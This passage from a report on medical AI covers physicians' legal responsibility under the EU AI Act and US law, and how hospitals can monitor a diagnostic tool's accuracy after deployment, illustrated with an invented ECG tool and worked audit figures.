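That limit matters because the physician may be held responsible for the decision. Kuang and colleagues found that the Singapore doctors hesitated to rely on AI alone partly because they worried about legal responsibility.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

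These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage.

Article 14 does not require a physician to confirm each result herself. The Act's requirement that two people verify certain results separately applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For the ECG tool, interpreting the output correctly means knowing that a positive result is right about 15% of the time in routine patients. Disregarding the output means being free to order an echocardiogram after a negative result. Like the FDA's test for exempt software, these provisions mainly concern what the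 system makes possible, so a hospital can formally comply even if its physicians have no time to consider the results.

Critics of human oversight would say it can be a way to shift blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls. The term fits a physician who has to sign off on messages she cannot check, with no error rates and no access to echocardiograms. It fits less well if she has a rule sheet and a confirmatory test, because she then controls what happens after the message.

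American professional guidance leaves the responsibility with the physician. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards advises that physicians should be able to give a rationale for following an AI recommendation and should document why if they depart from it. A physician can meet this standard without understanding the tool, but "The tool was positive" is not a good rationale. A good one would be "The message raised the chance to about 15%, and an ultrasound scan is harmless."

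US malpractice law generally requires physicians to give the care that a reasonably competent colleague would give. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this encourages physicians to use AI mainly to confirm standard care, since they risk liability if following unusual advice harms the patient. Ignoring AI may also carry risks. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors. These mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had detected an abnormality that the radiologist missed. Telling them how often the AI was wrong weakened this effect. They read only short written cases, so their decisions are only a rough guide to what a court would do. But the result gives hospitals another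 reason to record the AI's error rates and why physicians override it.

Pan and colleagues suggest dividing accountability according to what each party controls. The physician answers for her judgment about the individual patient, the hospital for local testing, workflow and monitoring, and the developer for the design, updates and known limitations. This is a proposal, not a statement of the law, but it fits tools whose results nobody can check by eye.

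Suppose the man with the routine ECG has no symptoms and gets a negative message, but a year later turns out to have had a weak heart all along. His physician followed the sheet and could not have known the message was wrong, so any fault would lie with the hospital or the developer, for example if they knew the tool had become less accurate and did nothing. If the breathless woman gets the same message and her physician sends her home without an echocardiogram, the physician is responsible even without knowing the message was wrong, because the woman's symptoms were reason enough to order the scan.

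## Monitoring accuracy when outcomes are late, missing or changed by treatment

Suppose the invented ECG tool's sensitivity falls from 85% to 60% a year after the hospital starts using it. The cause could be drift, a change over time in patients, equipment, practice or software that can affect accuracy. In 10,000 patients, the tool would now miss 120 weak hearts instead of 45. But it would flag about 16% of patients, compared with 17% before, and 98.6% of its negative messages would still be right. A physician who sends 20 flagged patients a year for echocardiograms would find about two weak hearts instead of three, and she could not distinguish that drop from chance.

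The hospital can monitor the tool better than any one physician can because it can combine the results of all the echocardiograms. When the tool works properly, they confirm about 64 weak hearts a quarter, and the count would usually vary by chance between 48 and 80. At a sensitivity of 60%, the count would average 45. The count is easy to track, but it would also fall if fewer of the patients had weak hearts. To tell whether this or a loss of sensitivity caused a fall, the hospital has to look for the cases the tool missed.

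### Why complaints and override rates are weak signals

Clinicians complain about problems they can see. At Mayo Clinic, whose radiology department runs 17 algorithms of its own, radiologists often reported missing results before the hospital began systematic monitoring in 2024, according to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*. A false negative message is harder to notice because it looks exactly like a true negative.

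Staff don't consistently report even the errors they can see. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. One difficulty they identified was getting users to record AI errors consistently, because recording them adds to users' work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns against depending on formal reports of harm, since hospitals file few of them for medical devices.

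The override rate is the share of results that clinicians reject. A low rate may mean that the tool is good or that people have stopped checking it, as the radiographers who edited fewer AI contours may have done. The rate is even less informative for the ECG message, because the physician cannot see whether the message is right and her override reflects her opinion of the patient. A sudden change in how clinicians use a tool justifies a phone call, though it may be unrelated to accuracy. When Mayo's radiologists seemed to be using one algorithm far more, Cook and colleagues traced the increase to a new user who was clicking on the wrong tool's results.

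Many departments do not check the AI's accuracy. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

### Auditing patients the tool did not flag

The strongest check is to give the reference test to a random sample of patients who tested negative. In the earlier example, the hospital scanned a fifth of the patients with negative results (1,658 people) and found 9 weak hearts. Correcting for verification bias gives an estimated 45 missed cases and a sensitivity of 85%.

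But 9 is a small count, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 17. The tool may therefore have missed between 21 and 85 people, and its true sensitivity may be between 75% and 92%. Even after 1,658 echocardiograms, the hospital could not be sure that the invented tool met its limit of 80%.

An audit of this size is better at detecting a large change than at measuring accuracy. If the number of missed cases doubled to 90, the sample would contain about 18 of them. A hospital that investigates whenever it finds 15 or more would catch this change about 79% of the time and investigate without cause in about 4% of years. It should audit about 32 scans a week throughout the year, so that a serious fault has a chance of showing up before the annual count.

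The hospital can do fewer scans by sampling more heavily from groups where misses are more likely. Suppose 1,500 of the 8,290 patients with negative messages are over 75, and they include 30 of the 45 missed cases. If the hospital scans 30% of the older patients and 10% of the others, it gets nearly the same precision with 1,129 scans instead of 1,658. Each weak heart found in an older patient counts as 3.3 missed cases, and each one found in a younger patient counts as 10. The sampling still has to be random within each age group.

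Besides the cost, checking negative AI results with echocardiograms requires patients' consent, because a well person with a negative result has no medical reason to have the test. The people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Audits of imaging tools are much easier because the image already exists. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that AI has classified as normal. This check matters most when AI reports those X-rays alone, since no radiologist would otherwise look at them.

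### Comparing results with later reports and diagnoses

An easier method is to compare the tool's results with documents that clinicians already write, such as radiology reports. Among the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed, this was the most common way of monitoring AI, and it was mostly done by hand.

These documents exist only for patients someone chose to test, so verification bias is a problem here too. The reports may also not be independent of the AI, because a radiologist who saw its result before writing the report may have followed it. That would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

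Diagnosis codes can also be wrong. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in health care, gives the example of sepsis labels, many of which will be false if they come from incorrect billing codes.

Some outcomes also arrive too late to be useful. If a tool predicts death within 30 days, the hospital waits a month to learn whether each prediction was right. If it predicts a second cancer, the wait may be years. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest tracking how well the tool predicts an earlier outcome, such as survival to five days. A drop in that accuracy would be an early warning, but this check would miss a fault that affects only predictions of later deaths.

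Language models can read thousands of reports quickly, but they also make errors. Suppose 1,000 patients have head CT scans and 100 of them have bleeding in the brain. An AI tool detects 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. A language model then reads the radiologists' reports. It correctly identifies 95 of the 100 patients with bleeding, but also records bleeding in 18 patients who had none, perhaps because their reports mention an old bleed.

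The hospital now counts 113 cases. If the language model's errors are unrelated to the AI tool's, the tool would have flagged about 86 of those cases, so its measured sensitivity is 76% instead of 90%. If an update to the language model doubles both of its error rates, measured sensitivity falls to 66%, although the AI tool has not changed.

Staff therefore need to check a random sample of the extracted diagnoses by hand, including reports in which the language model found nothing. They should also use the same model version and instructions throughout. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other clinical AI, recommends locking the grader's full configuration before testing it. It also cites evidence that graders told to check whether a note was complete detected deleted facts at a rate near chance. They did somewhat better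 only when they compared each fact in the transcript with the note. A hospital should therefore be wary of using such a grader to detect omissions from an AI summary, such as a penicillin allergy.

### Control cases, as in a laboratory

Clinical laboratories have long relied on instruments whose results nobody can check by eye. A technician cannot tell by looking at a tube of blood whether its potassium level is 4.1 or 5.1, so she regularly runs control samples with known values through the analyser. If a control falls outside its limits, the laboratory holds back patients' results until somebody finds the cause.

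A hospital can do the same for an AI tool with stored cases. For the invented ECG tool, it might keep 200 tracings, 100 from patients whose echocardiograms showed a weak heart and 100 from patients whose echocardiograms did not. It runs them when it installs the tool, records every answer, and runs them again after each software change. Guidance from two American organisations points the same way. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) recommends comparing AI outputs with known parameters. It also wants vendors to tell hospitals about updates that might call for an unplanned performance check. (The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and CHAI is the Coalition for Health AI.)

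Control cases are efficient because they compare the tool's earlier and later answers on the same tracing. Most tools of this kind should give the same answer to the same file every time, so if nobody has changed the software, even one different answer needs an explanation. Suppose that, after an update, the invented tool flags 75 of the 100 weak hearts instead of 85, because it misses 12 that it used to find and finds 2 that it used to miss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time, so the hospital has good reason to refuse the update. The same drop between two separate groups of 100 patients would not have been conclusive, because differences between the patients could more easily have produced it by chance.

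Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so staff would need to run each control case several times and compare the range of answers.

Because the control cases do not change, they cannot show that the patients have become older or that a nurse is putting the electrodes in the wrong place. They can also miss a fault in the data feed if staff load them directly into the tool. In Toronto, where the kidney model failed because new images arrived in a different file format, control images stored in the old format would have passed. Control cases should therefore enter the system by the same route as patients' data, as early in that route as possible. The hospital should also keep them from the vendor, who might train the next version on them.

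### Warning signs that need no outcomes

The remaining methods track the tool's inputs and outputs without checking which answers were right. They are fast and cheap, and they have mostly caught technical faults.

The most detailed account comes from Mayo Clinic, where Cook and colleagues describe automatic alerts and weekly charts for algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. For two of the algorithms, weekly runs dropped to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description of a type of MRI scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change in the hospital's computer systems had cut the algorithm off, and the team retired it because the hospital already used a similar model in other situations.

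A third problem, the repeated failure of an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck, took longer to understand. When the algorithm failed, staff had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 minutes to 44. The annual review linked the failures first to new CT scanners, and then to the very large images and thin slices that these scanners often produce. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm while developing a new model.

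All of these were failures to produce a result, so they do not show that the same monitoring would detect a model that still produces results but is wrong more often. People also already review the output of all 17 algorithms.

An input can also change without much effect on accuracy. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, that uses 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need a hospital stay. In mid-2023, monitoring detected a shift in one input, the latest value of a blood test called LDH. The shift was real, but the model gave LDH little weight. The paper presents this as a success for monitoring. The case shows that monitoring can detect a shift, but the paper gives no evidence that predictions had become worse.

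In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared monitoring a model's performance with monitoring its inputs, using X-rays from around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Measuring performance was a poor way to detect that the images had changed. They conclude that hospitals should also track inputs, which is reasonable as an early warning. But if inputs can change without a matching change in performance, an input alarm is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen. Whether their methods detected a change also depended heavily on the number of images and the kind of patients.

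Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls this concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the correct answer. For example, the ultrasound department might adopt a new way of measuring ejection fraction that gives lower readings. The ECGs would look the same, but more patients would count as having weak hearts.

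An AI tool's outputs are easy to monitor, but they barely change when its sensitivity falls if the condition is rare. Suppose about 200 patients a week have ECGs and the hypothetical tool normally flags 17.1% of them. The weekly figure would vary by chance alone, almost always falling between 9% and 25%.

| Change in the invented tool | Share of patients flagged | Would a weekly chart show it? |
|---|---|---|
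| None | 17.1% | |
| Specificity falls from 85% to 75% | 26.8% | Probably within a week or two |
| Sensitivity falls from 85% to 60% | 16.4% | No. It would take about 20,000 patients, or two years |

A chart of outputs is therefore good at detecting extra false alarms, which physicians might notice anyway, and nearly useless for detecting extra misses.

Disagreement among several models can identify doubtful cases. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to look for bleeding in the brain and compared their answers with a commercial tool's on 2,919 CT scans.

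| Answers of the five models | Commercial tool right | Commercial tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The models disagreed to some degree in 454 of the tool's 592 errors (77%). But the tool was also wrong in 138 of the 1,617 cases where the models fully agreed, or about one in 12. These errors mostly involved very small bleeds, or features that all six models mistook for bleeding. When the tool found no bleeding, the extra warnings were clearly worthwhile only if bleeding was common, at 30% of patients. At 5%, the tool was already right so often that the false warnings outweighed the benefit.

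Fang and colleagues propose tracking agreement over time to detect drift, but they did not test this. A small hospital would also struggle to build such a panel, because the panel's performance kept improving until its models were trained on about 10,000 labelled scans.

### How to estimate accuracy without outcomes

Some software goes further and estimates accuracy from the tool's own probabilities. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the expected number of weak hearts in a group of patients is the sum of their probabilities:

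Estimated sensitivity = sum of probabilities for flagged patients / sum of probabilities for all patients

The local test supplied corrected probabilities for the invented ECG tool, averaging 0.54% for patients with negative messages and 7.1%, 16.3% and 41.2% for the three positive groups. The sums are as follows:

- Negative messages: 8,290 × 0.0054 = 45
- Positive messages: 1,000 × 0.071 + 440 × 0.163 + 270 × 0.412 = 254
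- Estimated sensitivity: 254 / (254 + 45) = 85%

The hospital gets the right answer without doing any new echocardiograms. The estimate will also stay roughly right if the hospital starts seeing more high-risk patients, as long as the predicted probabilities of a weak heart still match patients' actual chances of having one.

Estimating sensitivity from the tool's own probabilities fails when those probabilities become wrong. Suppose a new filter in the ECG machines hides the signs of a weak heart in 75 of the 255 patients the tool used to flag, and the tool now gives each of them a probability of about 0.54%. True sensitivity is now 60%, but the formula still estimates 84% because it uses the tool's probabilities to count missed cases, and those 75 probabilities add up to less than half a case.

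A hospital can use such an estimate to track changes in its mix of patients, but not as evidence that the tool still works. The hospital may be unable to calculate one, because American ECG tools of this kind do not display a probability.

Methods that compare predictions with known outcomes avoid this problem, but they need labelled cases. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct such failures, therefore describes them as more suitable for periodic audits than for real-time monitoring. El Arab and colleagues conclude that direct evidence on monitoring tools in live use is still limited. A sensible arrangement is to use the quick signals to choose when to run an audit, which can then show whether accuracy has fallen.

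### When treatment makes a correct alert look wrong

Some predictions turn out false because physicians acted on them. If a tool warns that a patient is heading for septic shock and the physician gives antibiotics in time to prevent it, the records will show a warning and no shock.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop septic shock without extra treatment. An alert flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and clinicians treat everyone it flags.

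| | No extra treatment | Treatment prevents half of the cases | Treatment prevents three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop shock | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who develop shock | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 50% |

The alert is equally accurate in all three columns, but it appears less accurate as treatment improves. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a tool that was preventing 60 cases of shock. Retraining the model on the same records would be even riskier, because it would learn that the patients it used to flag are at low risk.

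The problem is serious for predictions of later events that treatment can prevent. It hardly affects the hypothetical ECG tool, as long as patients have their echocardiograms before starting any heart drugs.

One remedy is to count only the patients who received standard care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers this for a sepsis tool that estimates the risk of shock under standard care. But clinicians probably withhold antibiotics from flagged patients who look well, so the flagged patients who stay on standard care are not typical of all flagged patients. Statisticians can partly correct for this with weights. If clinicians leave one in four patients of a certain kind untreated, each of those untreated patients counts as four. Weighting fails if clinicians always treat some kinds of patient, or if they act on something unrecorded, such as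 how ill the patient looks.

Another remedy is to use the treatment's effect to estimate how many cases there would have been without it. If a trial has shown that the treatment prevents half of the cases, the 40 cases among flagged patients would have been 40 / (1 − 0.5), or 80, without treatment, and the predictive value is 40% again. But if the treatment actually prevents only a quarter, there would have been about 53 cases, and the predictive value is 27%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* presents a more elaborate version, which separates the alert's effect on treatment from the treatment's effect on the outcome. It recovered the true sensitivity, specificity and predictive values in simulated data, where the researchers could ensure that its assumptions held.

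The most convincing remedy is to hide a random share of the alerts and see what happens to those patients. If the hospital hides one in ten, physicians get no warning about 20 flagged patients. About 8 of them develop shock, including about 4 who would have avoided it if the hospital had shown the alerts. With only 20 patients, the true predictive value could still be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

Hiding some alerts from clinicians is hard to justify once good evidence shows that the alerts help. It is easier to defend when nobody knows whether they do, an ethics committee has approved the study, and clinicians still watch patients as closely as they did before the tool arrived. A hospital can avoid this by introducing the alert ward by ward in random order and running it silently on the wards still waiting.

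It may be better to ask whether acting on the alert helps patients. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol for a randomised trial they cannot run and then imitate it with existing records. The protocol must specify who is eligible, what clinicians do after an alert, what the comparison is and when follow-up starts. In the example, such a study should show that alerts prevent shock, even though they look inaccurate. The result can still be misleading if patients who received alert-guided care differed from the others in unrecorded ways.

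### When to review, restrict or shut down

A hospital should decide in advance how it will respond to each warning, but the literature offers little guidance. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, there are still no specified rules for when a monitoring signal should trigger a new evaluation. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have an owner and "stop rules" but gives no thresholds.

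For the invented ECG tool, the hospital could use these:

| Signal from the invented tool | Response |
|---|---|
| In one week, it flags fewer than 9% or more than 25% of patients | Review the machines, the data feed and the mix of patients |
| Echocardiograms confirm fewer than 48 weak hearts in a quarter | Review, and bring forward the audit of negative messages |
| The yearly audit of negative messages finds 15 to 20 weak hearts | Review each missed case and extend the audit |
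| The hospital buys a new type of ECG machine | Restrict: no messages for its tracings until the tool passes a local test on them |
| After an update, the tool loses many more control cases than it gains | Restrict: keep the old version |
| The yearly audit finds 21 or more weak hearts | Shut down |
| Messages appear in the wrong patients' records | Shut down the same day |

The figure of 21 comes from the hospital's own limit. If the audit finds that many, even the upper end of the 95% interval for sensitivity is below 80%.

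The weekly limits are deliberately wide, so a stable tool would cross them by chance about once in seven years. With limits that a stable tool crosses in one week out of 22, a dozen tools would produce about 28 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

Reviewers should look for the cause before anyone removes the tool. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, which compares AI monitoring with drug safety monitoring, warns that hospitals may disable a system they could have corrected and disrupt the work that depends on it. The Mayo team, for example, chose a narrower response and excluded large images. But the hospital should not wait for an explanation if patients could be harmed in the meantime.

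The invented ECG tool would be easy to shut down, because under its rules a negative message never cancels an echocardiogram. A department where radiologists no longer read "normal" X-rays can switch off its tool only if it has people to read them, so it should work out who they would be before it starts using the tool this way.

After a shutdown, the hospital also has to consider the patients who received negative messages since the last satisfactory check. It may need to contact those with symptoms or other risk factors and offer them an echocardiogram.

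### What regulators, accreditors and registries ask for

American policy so far consists mostly of questions and voluntary guidance. On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in practice (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). In its *Request For Public Comment*, the FDA acknowledges that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. The agency also asks what should trigger a closer look and how to respond when performance falls. It states that the document is not guidance and proposes no change in policy.

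On 18 August 2026, the agency followed it with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the forms of monitoring the discussion paper covers, including repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of output and watching for drift. The agency also asks how to divide this work between manufacturers, hospitals and others, and how a manufacturer should detect changes in a language model that another company supplies. The discussion paper is not binding either. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it received more than 500 comments.

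The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. In the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, notes that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices. The trade would be risky for tools whose results nobody can check by eye, because a fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed for a year even in a hospital that is looking for it. It would be more reasonable if the FDA required random audits of negative results rather than accepting drift alarms alone.

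The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, which is also voluntary, recommends more frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions. It advises hospitals to decide who will do the monitoring when they negotiate the contract, to record AI-related harm and near misses in their existing incident systems, and to share these reports confidentially with an independent organisation. It does not set sample sizes or accuracy limits.

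In 2026 the Joint Commission began certifying hospitals for responsible use of AI, and its requirements include monitoring. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the programme does not certify individual AI products. A hospital's certificate is therefore not evidence that its ECG tool is accurate.

Registries could help with the shortage of cases at any one hospital. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs one for imaging AI. ACR's *Assess-AI* describes how the registry tracks equipment, protocols and software versions, measures how often the AI agrees with radiology reports, and compares each site with similar ones. If agreement falls at one hospital but not at others using the same version, the cause is probably local, but if it falls everywhere after an update, the cause is probably the software.

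Few health systems took part at first. An undated Radiology Business article, *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, reported that four were fully live and dozens more were preparing to join. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists also has a voluntary registry, but Chow and colleagues reported in 2025 that it recorded only where hospitals used AI, not how well the AI performed.

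The American registry also depends on radiology reports, so a radiologist's agreement with the AI can count as accuracy even when both are wrong. ACR lists 12 uses, such as bleeding in the brain, neck fractures and bone age, all of which a radiologist can assess on the image. None is a prediction from an ECG, so hospitals with a tool like the invented one would have to pool their audits of negative messages themselves.
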